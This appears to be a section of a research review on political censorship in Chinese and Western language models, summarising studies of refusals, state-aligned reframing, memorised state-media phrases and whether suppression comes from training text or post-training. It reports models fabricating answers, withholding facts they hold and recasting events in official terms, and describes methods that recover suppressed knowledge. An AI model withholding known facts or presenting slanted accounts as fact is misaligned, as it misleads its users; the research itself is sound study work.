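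- **Refutation** disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China showed he was a democracy activist.
- **Avoidance** leaves out the main point. Asked about internet censorship, a model left out the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and wrote that the government manages the internet according to law.
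- **Fabrication** supplies something false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

A model may invent an answer because it was trained on little text about the subject rather than because of censorship, as Pan and Xu acknowledge. Western models also got 6 to 10% of responses completely wrong.

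The Chinese and Western models overlap on this measure, because BaiChuan and ChatGLM did about as well as the GPT models. But BaiChuan had fewer chances to be wrong because it often refused to answer. If its 8% rate of completely inaccurate answers is a share of all its responses, including refusals, the rate among the answers it gave is about 21%.

Answer lengths also overlap. With refusals removed, DeepSeek and ChatGLM wrote answers about as long as GPT-4's or slightly longer. But DeepSeek wrote much shorter answers on sensitive subjects. At one setting, its answers averaged 386 characters over all 145 questions, compared with 579 on the less sensitive ones. GPT-4's averages were 390 and 416.

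### The less sensitive questions

Pan and Xu marked 30 of the 145 questions as less sensitive, because the government permits discussion of their subjects or publicises its own account of them. These include questions about Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution, George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the law against domestic violence. The researchers used their own judgement to choose the questions, then searched Baidu to check that information was available.

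The gap in refusals was much smaller on these 30 questions. This counts against the explanations that Chinese models refused more because they were less capable or because their customers had different tastes, since either should have raised refusals here too. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that material was missing from the training text, because the researchers chose subjects that Baidu covers, and a model trained on censored Chinese text would also do better on those.

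Pan and Xu compared how often the same models refused in Chinese and in English to test whether censored Chinese training text caused the refusals. If it did, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese. Models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and Western models. They conclude that training text may contribute to the gap between the two groups of models but cannot explain all of it.

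Of the four Chinese models studied, ChatGLM refused least often and was the only one released before China's Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with regulation having increased refusals, but an observational study can't establish that. ChatGLM also had academic origins, which may have made its developers less cautious.

### From refusal to reframing

Refusals may be a poor guide to how newer models differ. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that accept both pictures and text. Seven are Chinese. The other two are Pixtral, from the French company Mistral, and Meta's Llama 3.2.

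The researchers showed each model 200 images connected with Chinese politics and asked for a description. For 52 of the subjects, they also asked about the person or event by name, without a picture. In a third test, they reduced 14 well-known images to outlines, silhouettes and other simplified versions. They asked everything in Chinese and English, three times each, which produced 21,708 responses.

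Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 then judged every response for refusal and, separately, for "state-aligned framing". A response has state-aligned framing if it promotes the Chinese government's account of the subject over the documented record. One tested model described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade. Another called a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre. A count of refusals misses such answers because they contain no apology. The researchers' keyword search for refusals found 73% of the explicit refusals but only 4.6% of the state-aligned answers.

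The paper follows Alibaba's Qwen through four generations:

| Model | Released | Refusals | State-aligned framing | Median answer length, without refusals (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

The newest Qwen model used the Chinese government's framing in a third of its responses, so the drop in refusals does not by itself show that Qwen has become more open.

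It is less clear why the framing increased. The newer models write longer answers, which leaves more room for official phrases, although Qwen3.5 wrote slightly less than Qwen3-VL and still used more state-aligned framing. The newer models may also recognise more of the pictures, and a model that doesn't recognise a protest can't repeat the official account of it. The models differ in size and design too. Four generations are also too few for a firm statistical result, because even a perfectly steady rise gives a p-value of 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

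Across the nine models, the Chinese ones used state-aligned framing in 12.9% of responses and the Western ones in 4.0%. The figures were 18.4% and 5.9% on the 155 most sensitive images, and 3.5% and 0.4% on the other 45, such as the standard portrait of Mao. As in Pan and Xu's results, the gap is mostly confined to sensitive subjects.

All these figures depend on the judge. Chinese models showed 3.2 times as much state-aligned framing as Western ones when Claude judged the responses, but 1.6 times as much when GPT-5.5 or the human experts did. On a sample of 200 responses, each AI judge missed more than half of the cases that most of the three experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher. The experts also often disagreed.

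Yang and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the two groups when they counted each model once and corrected for the number of tests. All seven Chinese models used more state-aligned framing in Chinese than either Western model did. With only two Western models, however, this would happen by chance one time in 36, and four of the seven Chinese models are versions of Qwen.

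DeepSeek's models changed in a similar direction. *China's Global AI Firewall* (China Media Project, 2025) reports tests of three of them on sensitive questions in Chinese. V3 (December 2024) answered 52% completely, the first R1 (January 2025) answered 30%, and the R1 update, R1-0528 (May 2025), answered 2%, or one question. The first R1 often explored a question at length, while the update mostly gave short, evasive answers that read like official statements.

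### Questions about other countries

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak Asian studies institute CEIAS, tests whether Chinese models also bring Beijing's positions into answers about other countries. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. The subjects ranged from food and geography to elections, human rights and the war in Ukraine. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 0 meant the answer kept to the country in question and 3 meant it barely mentioned the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric.

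About one in ten English answers scored 2 or 3, meaning that material about China replaced much or all of the answer. Most of these dropped the original question entirely. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

The subject of a question affected the answer more than the country did. Answers about food, geography, history and education were generally clear, whatever the country. Questions about human rights or political opposition could produce Chinese slogans even when the country had little to do with China. When asked how a country treated its political opposition, Kimi failed 69% of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 failed 19% of the time.

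Taiwan was the exception, because models failed even on harmless questions about it. Qwen 3.5's answer to a question about Taiwanese food began with the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Across all 40 questions about Taiwan, Qwen failed 97.5% of the time, DeepSeek 90%, Kimi 87.5% and Zhipu's GLM-5 50%.

CEIAS did not test any Western models, so its results show how Chinese models differ from one another but not how far they differ from Western ones. It asked each question once per language. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions or use altered versions of the models. A user who ran the same models directly might get different answers.

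### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models (the original R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

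The political test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a technology news site. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading Party talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights, so a service filter in China could not have caused the difference.

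NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a later test, in November 2025. Moonshot's model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested by then. These scores can't be compared with those for V3.1 because the later test had more questions.

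CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the DeepSeek announcement that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Independent researchers found a gap in the same direction, and the department's position doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong. But a test about Chinese politics cannot show whether American models repeat misleading claims by the American government.

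Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), an opinion article in favour of restricting Chinese models, states that CAISI has found that ideological alignment deepens with every new Chinese model. The Kimi K2 results don't fit that claim, since Kimi was about as censored as an older DeepSeek model in Chinese and "relatively uncensored" in English. CAISI also doesn't publish a political score in every evaluation, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers only the model's abilities and cost.

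### The gap between the groups and the spread within them

On Chinese politics, Chinese models differ from one another far more than Western models do. In Pan and Xu's test, refusal rates ranged over 50 percentage points among the Chinese models and less than three among the Western ones. ChatGLM, at 10%, was much closer to the GPT models than to BaiChuan.

Models from a single developer can also differ widely. State-aligned framing in Qwen models rose from 4.8% to 33.0% in just over a year. The earlier figure is close to the 4.0% average for the two Western models. DeepSeek's share of complete answers fell from 52% to 2% in about six months. A result for one Chinese model is therefore a poor guide to another, or to the same company's next release.

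Even the ranking of the models depends on the test. Qwen 3.5 rarely inserted Chinese positions into answers about other countries, but in the picture test a smaller version used more state-aligned framing than any other model. The two versions may differ, but the tests also measure different things, since a model can describe Estonia fairly and still follow the official account of Xinjiang.

Western models differ little from one another partly because most of the questions concern subjects that the Chinese government censors. Western developers have little reason to train their models to avoid these subjects. Noels and colleagues asked about political figures from many countries and found censorship in Western models too.

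Buyl and colleagues found that models' ratings of political figures varied with the developer's region. The ratings also differed between Alibaba's and Baidu's models, although both companies work under the same content rules. The developer's country therefore helps predict a model's political answers, but so do the company and the model version.

### Which subjects show the difference

Pan and Xu report that the Chinese models refused questions about democratic movements most often. In the full order they give for BaiChuan, ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans came second, followed by protests, religious issues such as Falun Gong, questions about Taiwan, Hong Kong and the South China Sea, and then freedom of expression. The models seldom refused questions about historical events, Chinese leaders or government policies.

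The Chinese government publishes a great deal about Xi Jinping, so a model can answer questions about him at length and keep to the official account. Questions about dissidents are harder to answer because there is often no approved account.

The tests found little difference outside politics, although political censorship sometimes affects answers to ordinary questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. CEIAS also cites earlier research that found Party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism. These cases suggest that words associated with a sensitive subject may affect a model's answers even when the user has no political purpose.

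### Whether the difference appears in English

Chinese models follow the government's line in English too, but usually less often:

| Models | What the test counted | In Chinese | In English | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Agreement with Party talking points | 26% | 7% | NIST |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Agreement with misleading Party talking points | 12% | 5% | Ticong |
| Kimi K2.5 | China displaces the answer, ten most sensitive topics | 83% | 41% | CEIAS |
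| DeepSeek V3.2 | The same | 75% | 35% | CEIAS |
| GLM-5 | The same | 62% | 8% | CEIAS |
| Qwen 3.5 | The same | About 14% | About 14% | CEIAS |
| Seven Chinese picture models | State-aligned framing | 18.7% | 7.1% | Yang and colleagues |
| Two Western picture models | State-aligned framing | 6.4% | 1.6% | Yang and colleagues |

Testing a model in only one language can be misleading. Of the four models CEIAS tested, GLM-5 did best in English, but it failed on most of the sensitive questions in Chinese.

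Other tests found almost no effect of language. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts, in which the answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, tested five Chinese chatbots on false pro-Beijing claims and found that they failed 60% of the time across English and Mandarin prompts. Both tests concentrated on claims or subjects on which Beijing has a firm position, where the prompt's language may matter less. If the testers used the companies' own apps, a service filter may also have blocked the same subjects in every language.

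*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news, each asked in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. The study found substantially more bias in R1 and found that bias depended on the language.

Pan and Xu found that the developer's country mattered much more than the language, while Yang and colleagues found that the two mattered about equally. The results probably differ because Pan and Xu's concerns refusals and Yang and colleagues' concerns framing. In the picture test, models refused slightly less often in Chinese than in English but used the government's framing nearly three times as often.

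The two Western models also used more state-aligned framing in Chinese than in English. Their rate in Chinese was 6.4%, almost as high as the Chinese models' rate in English. A user who consults a Western model to avoid Beijing's account may therefore lose part of the benefit by asking in Chinese.

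## Whether political divergence comes from the training text or from later training

A Chinese model that doesn't give the facts about Xinjiang may not have learned them, or post-training may have taught it not to state them. For well-known subjects, the evidence mostly points to post-training. It is much less clear how far the training text slants a model's answers or leaves gaps on obscure subjects.

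The difference matters because a fact that a model has learned but doesn't state may still help it in other tasks, such as detecting another model's errors. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports a test in which Alibaba's Qwen3 models judged whether their own answers on censored subjects were false. When the answers were presented as another model's work, the Qwen models judged them nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini did.

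### How to tell the two apart

A refusal alone doesn't show whether a model lacks information or was trained to withhold it. Some of the refusals that Noels and colleagues counted were statements that the model did not know the politician, which may have been true. But models often invent an answer when they have little information, so unusual caution about certain politicians could also be a form of censorship.

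Researchers have used several better tests:

| Test | Result that suggests the model holds the facts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two models with the same pretraining | One answers and the other doesn't | Later training may have added facts to the one that answers |
| Compare a model's reasoning with its answer | Facts in the reasoning are absent from the answer | Useless if the model writes no reasoning |
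| Retrain the model on unrelated material | It states facts that the new material did not contain | Facts that stay absent may still be hidden |
| Test the base model, before post-training | It states what the finished model withholds | Base models are poor at answering questions |
| Change the model's internal activity | Censorship becomes weaker or stronger | Doesn't reveal which stage of training caused it |

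These tests are better at finding knowledge than at proving that it is missing, because when every test fails to produce a fact, the model may not have it or the suppression may be unusually thorough.

### Models with the same pretraining

DeepSeek built both R1 and the released version of V3 on the same base model, so any text it left out of pretraining should be missing from both. For *R1dacted*, researchers gathered questions on Chinese political subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed questions that American models flagged as unsafe and kept 10,030 that R1 censored. They then put the same questions to V3:

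| Response | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock answer favourable to China | 97.3% | 12.92% |
| Refusal | 2.7% | 0.48% |
| Neither | 0% | 86.6% |

The two models share their pretraining, so the difference between them points to later training. But the table exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose questions on which R1 had already failed. The gap between V3 and the first R1 was much smaller in the China Media Project's test, which did not select questions this way. The released V3 had also gone through post-training, so its censored answers could come from either pretraining or post-training.

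R1 itself held much of the information. When the researchers got it to reason before answering, it fully answered 97.86% of the questions.

DeepSeek also distilled R1 into six smaller models, four based on Qwen and two on Meta's Llama. On the same 10,030 questions, the Qwen-based models gave censored responses 0.26% to 0.30% of the time, and the Llama-based ones 0.15% to 0.25%. If Chinese pretraining were enough to produce R1's kind of censorship, the Qwen-based models should have shown much more of it.

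*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found more censorship in the larger Llama-based model. The model refused requests about Taiwan, human rights and sensitive historical events, while Meta's original Llama did not. Meta had chosen the pretraining text, so these refusals must have come from DeepSeek's training. The two findings are compatible because a model can refuse something in many subject areas and still answer most questions. Rager and colleagues searched for subjects the model refuses, while the other researchers measured how often it censored its answers to a fixed set of questions.

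A small amount of later training can produce censorship. In another *R1dacted* experiment, researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples. After training on this mixture, a Qwen model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, and its scores in mathematics and science did not fall much. The censorship also spread to some other Chinese political subjects, so a developer can suppress more than it intended.

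### The reasoning and the answer

R1 normally shows its reasoning before its answer, which lets researchers look for information that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. They used DeepSeek's own online service in February and March 2025.

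The service blocked four requests and returned nothing for eight others. In another 72 cases, or 11.1%, the reasoning contained keywords from the topic but the answer contained none of them. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming. Answers about law, politics and history had the highest rates of censorship, and the researchers detected none in answers about science and the environment.

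They also gave R1's reasoning to V3 and compared the answer V3 wrote with R1's own. V3's answer often included words such as "transparency", "government" and "objective" that were missing from R1's. This is useful evidence that R1 withholds material, although V3 is an imperfect standard because it censors some subjects too.

The keyword count is weaker evidence about R1's knowledge. Each keyword came from the researchers' request, so R1 could repeat it in its reasoning without having any information about the event. Counting keywords also misses the most common kind of censorship in *R1dacted*, where R1 writes no reasoning.

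### What retraining brings back

The American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer political questions, using 40,000 prompts on about 300 topics it had identified as censored, and released the result as R1 1776. R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 questions in *R1dacted*, but the retraining may have taught it the answers.

The researchers also compared R1 1776's answers with those they had recovered from the original R1. GPT-4.1 judged the original R1 more accurate on 58.17% of 600 sampled questions, and OpenAI's o3 did so on 62.5%. For example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. The original R1 correctly traced his activism to the late 1970s and described him as a signatory of the manifesto. AI judges can be wrong, but R1 could evidently answer many of these questions without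 Perplexity's data.

Retraining may also leave a model's tendency to censor in place. Rager and colleagues tested a smaller version of R1 1776 that stores its weights less precisely to save memory. This compressed version refused questions in ten groups of Chinese political subjects, while the uncompressed version refused none. When asked about Tiananmen in 1989, the compressed version declined to answer, while the uncompressed version described protests by students, intellectuals and workers. Perplexity had been offering the compressed version to customers and corrected the problem in April 2025.

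Retraining on unrelated material is a better test of what a model already knows. *Censored LLMs* used GPT-5.2 to generate 960 questions on 12 politically sensitive subjects, including Tiananmen, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. It tested models on 90 that a Qwen3 model had answered especially inaccurately, and used GPT-4.1 mini to compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers might include. The study then trained two Qwen3 models on general examples of honesty unrelated to these subjects. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model stated 26% of the facts before this training and 73% after it.

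The training examples did not contain these facts, so the model must have already contained the information. It probably did not pick them up from a Western model's wording, since examples the censored models wrote themselves generally worked better than those from Western models. Other methods that involved no retraining also got the larger Qwen3 model to describe restrictions on the Uyghur language in schools. By default, it had answered the same question by praising the government's protection of Uyghur culture.

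The 73% may be higher than for censored subjects in general, because the researchers favoured questions that Qwen sometimes answered truthfully over questions it always refused. This makes the sample lean towards subjects on which Qwen has some knowledge.

### Base models before post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with the finished models their developers made from them. They described disputes between two countries to each model and asked which country had acted more justifiably. In one example, a country shoots down a military plane that has entered its airspace. The researchers swapped the countries' names and roles so that a model would not appear biased just because it tended to favour the country named first.

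They measured how much each model favoured China using the natural logarithm of the odds. Zero is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. These are the results in English for the four Chinese models:

| Model | Developer | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
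| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Post-training moved Qwen from roughly neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. No other Chinese model clearly favoured China after post-training, and Yi shifted slightly away from China. GLM's starting point is doubtful because its base model behaved differently from the other six and may already have been trained on question-and-answer data.

Three Western models, from Meta, Google and Mistral, moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04 during post-training. Part of the difference between Chinese and Western models may therefore come from Western developers' post-training. Bladon and Bent could not tell whether any developer intended the change, since training a model to be helpful or harmless can shift its preferences as a side effect.

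The study measured preferences, so it can't show whether the base models knew the facts that finished models withhold. It also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and tested only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Bladon and Bent accept that a base model may have a leaning their multiple-choice questions don't detect.

### Inside the model

Two studies from 2026 looked for traces of censorship in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a reference model to reproduce another model's activations on ordinary prompts. They then looked for prompts on which the activations still differed, since these might reveal behaviour that ordinary prompts don't trigger.

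For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference on politically sensitive Chinese subjects was four to five standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. A similar comparison with Llama 2 showed no such increase. This suggests that Qwen's post-training specifically changed how it processes these subjects. For an older DeepSeek model, the difference was only about one to two standard deviations, which is weak evidence. Haselhorst and colleagues say their method can't show whether a developer intended the change.

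Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1. They found a pattern of activity in Qwen, with no counterpart in Llama, that controls both censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's account. Adjusting this pattern made these behaviours stronger or weaker. In Llama they found a pattern linked to claims of American superiority. These results show that the political behaviour is in the models' weights and not just in a filter applied by the service. But both models had already gone through post-training, so the patterns could have formed then or during pretraining.

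### Evidence that the training text matters

DeepSeek wrote in its 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V2 that it removed "contentious content" from the pretraining text to reduce bias from particular regional cultures. The company also blames this filtering for the model's weaker score on exam questions about morality, and it associates those questions with American values. The filter therefore seems to have affected more than Chinese politics. However, the report does not list the events or documents that DeepSeek removed, and it describes V2, not the later base model behind R1.

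After retraining, the smaller Qwen3 model still did not state 27% of the facts in the test, and no method eliminated false answers in either model. Missing training text could explain these failures, but so could suppression that the retraining did not undo. The facts came from GPT-4.1 mini, and a small model may not know all of them even if nobody censored its training text.

Qiu and colleagues found another possible sign that text was missing from the training data. About a quarter of their historical topics triggered censorship, but R1's answers on history generally matched its reasoning. They suggest that the reasoning itself may have drifted from the topic because of filtering in the base model, bias in its training data or both.

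All seven of Bladon and Bent's base models favoured China more when given the disputes in Chinese, by 0.06 to 0.81. Post-training did not significantly increase this effect on average. Chinese training text may therefore make a model somewhat more favourable to China before any post-training. The effect could also come from the translations, which imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. Waight and colleagues provide stronger evidence that text alone can cause a slant. They gave a model extra pretraining on state media, and its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government.

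Refusal rates are less useful for this comparison because a model can avoid a question without refusing it. Pan and Xu found that language affected refusals much less than the developer's country did. But according to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), 23% of political answers in Chinese avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. A small difference in refusals between languages therefore doesn't rule out a larger effect of the training text on the answers' content.

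### How the two sources share the effect

Later training probably causes most of the refusals and stock answers on well-known subjects in the DeepSeek and Qwen models that researchers have examined. Several kinds of evidence make this conclusion fairly firm. R1 and V3 behave differently despite sharing the same pretraining, a Llama model acquired refusals from DeepSeek's training, and a Qwen model recovered facts after unrelated retraining.

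Later training may also cause most of the pro-China slant, but this is less certain. Bladon and Bent's result for Qwen is striking, but the other Chinese models they tested changed much less or ended up near neutral. Training text and later training can also reinforce each other. If a model was trained on many official accounts of Xinjiang, a few approved examples in later training may be enough to make it favor those accounts.

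Nobody has measured how much knowledge Chinese models lack because of censored text. Researchers could compare what Chinese and Western base models know about two sets of events that are equally prominent outside China, one censored by the Chinese government and one not. If the Chinese models knew less only about the censored events, missing text would be the likely cause. Local protests and little-known dissidents would make a better test than Tiananmen, because so many foreign pages mention Tiananmen that a filter is unlikely to catch them all.

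The evidence may not hold for the newest models, because most of these tests used small models or DeepSeek and Qwen models from 2024 and 2025. If a developer filters its training text more thoroughly, its next model could lack knowledge that its current model has but withholds, and users might see little change in the answers.

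## Chinese state media in the training data of Western models

Western and Chinese developers collect some of the same Chinese web pages, so any slant in that text can reach Western models too. In six studies, Waight and colleagues looked for state-coordinated media (news text that the Chinese state scripts or selects) in an open training corpus and in commercial models, and tested how such text changes a model's answers.

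Their collection of state text includes 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers, both party and commercial, published between 2012 and 2022 on instructions from the central government. The other 198,872 articles come from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that Alibaba developed, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department, to teach Xi Jinping's political thought.

### State text in an open corpus

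The first study compared this collection with about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, one of the less polluted multilingual corpora. Waight and colleagues divided each document into overlapping sequences of five words and measured how many sequences two documents share. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the measure is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in first document × sequences in second document)

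The researchers counted two documents as a match if their similarity was at least 0.2. For example, two documents with 500 sequences each match if they share at least 100. Two research assistants checked this threshold by reading samples of pairs. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% involved copying, either between the two documents or from a common source, and the other put the figure at 94.8%.

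More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate was between 3.28% and 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

When the researchers searched for state text and Chinese Wikipedia text in the same way, state text had about 12 times as many matches. About 41 times as many documents matched state text as came from Wikipedia's own site, but this comparison favours state media because it counts copies of state text on any site and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia.

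Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news website, so a Western developer who blocked all of those sites would still leave most of the matches in the data. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction. Some outlets have to carry the government's scripts, but Waight and colleagues think the matches more often come from standard official wording that has spread across the Chinese internet.

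The 1.64% is the share of documents that contain a substantial amount of state wording. Most of these documents are not complete reprints, so state wording must make up less than 1.64% of the text. But the collection covers only part of what the Chinese state publishes. The researchers found higher match rates when they searched for text from Xinhua and from the main evening news on state television.

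### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so nobody outside the companies can search it for state-coordinated media. But a model can reproduce some passages that appeared often in its training data. Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the models' continuations with the original text.

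A continuation counted as memorised if the number of character edits needed to turn it into the real ending was less than 40% of the length of the longer of the two. The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. These rates were at least as high as the rates for about 1,000 phrases typical of other Chinese web pages.

These percentages don't measure how much state media the companies used. The researchers chose common phrases because models memorise repeated text more easily. They also cite an estimate that one older model had memorised only about 1% of its training data.

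The researchers estimated how predictable the phrases were and found the state phrases less predictable than the ordinary ones, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that official language is so formulaic that a model can guess the next words. A model could still have learned a slogan from a foreign newspaper that quoted it. To test whether the training data included whole articles, the researchers took random three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripts, and the models could continue some of these as well. A three-sentence passage is more likely than a slogan to have come from the article itself or a copy.

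### An experiment with Llama 2

Memorised phrases are evidence that a model was trained on state text, but not that the text changed the views expressed in its answers. For the third study, Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model with 13 billion parameters. Its original training data had contained very little Chinese, and so probably almost no Chinese state media.

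They made three versions of the model, each with a different set of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, similar to the scripted ones in topic, date and length;
- random web pages from CulturaX, without any that matched state media.

The researchers then used the same English examples to teach every version to answer questions, and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about Chinese politics. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a version that had no additional pretraining. The "win rate" is the share of questions on which the retrained model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government, so 50% would mean no difference.

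After only 6,400 scripted articles, the win rate was almost 80%. Training continued to 64,000 documents, when the versions gave these answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?":

| Additional training text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds power |
| Web pages from CulturaX | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
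| Scripted news | No, its socialist system is a form of democracy |

All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. Random web pages had a weaker effect, so Chinese text in general can't explain the whole change. Unscripted news also had a weaker effect, so additional Chinese newspaper coverage of the same events can't fully explain it either. Since state-controlled newspapers also published the unscripted articles, the gap between scripted and unscripted news probably understates the effect of state control. None of the three sets consisted of independent journalism in Chinese, which would have been a useful fourth comparison.

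The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers also changed, but less.

The experiment gave state text more influence than it would normally have. The model received the articles at the end of pretraining, and later text tends to affect a model more than earlier text. It also received them without other text mixed in, whereas at the rate found in CulturaX, a developer would need about 390,000 Chinese documents to get 6,400 that match state media. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but they say they don't know how closely it resembles the training of a commercial model. They present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism.

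### The same questions in Chinese and English

If Chinese state text has influenced commercial models, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In November 2023, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that both were in the same language, and asked nine research assistants which was more favourable to the government, leader or institution concerned. The assistants didn't know which answer came from the Chinese question.

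For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other countries, which is no different from guessing. So GPT-3.5 wasn't just more positive about everything in Chinese, and the translations didn't make every Chinese answer sound more positive.

In 2024 the researchers used language models as judges to test more models with a larger set of questions. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the answer to the Chinese question was more favourable to China:

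| Model | Answer to the Chinese question more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Within each company, the more capable model showed the larger difference, so this problem doesn't seem to disappear as models improve. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models, which could have introduced bias, but the results hardly changed when the researchers used human judgements to correct for the AI judges' errors.

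It is harder to show that state control causes the difference. Chinese people may write more favourably about their own country than foreigners do, even without a government telling them to. Waight and colleagues consider separating these two explanations their main task. Results for other countries help to some extent. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, with rates from 53.5% to 77.8%, but showed no clear preference for Britain or the United States. National pride doesn't easily explain why models would favour North Korea more in Chinese, but the Chinese government's foreign policy might.

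These questions were quite artificial, so the fifth study used questions from real users. The researchers took 822 Chinese prompts that mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They added 130 questions from Zhihu and Baidu's question-and-answer site. All four commercial models were again more favourable in Chinese.

The researchers estimate that only about 1.7% of Chinese-language conversations in WildChat begin with a prompt about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these prompts, 46 asked ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a document for work, and 29 asked for information or an opinion. A slanted answer may therefore end up in text that someone else reads without knowing that ChatGPT wrote it.

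### Thirty-seven other countries

The sixth study tested whether the same pattern exists outside China. Waight and colleagues selected 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Poland and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Much of what a model learns in that language about the country's politics probably comes from the country's own media. They asked GPT and Claude models, in both English and the national language, about each country's government, institutions and leaders.

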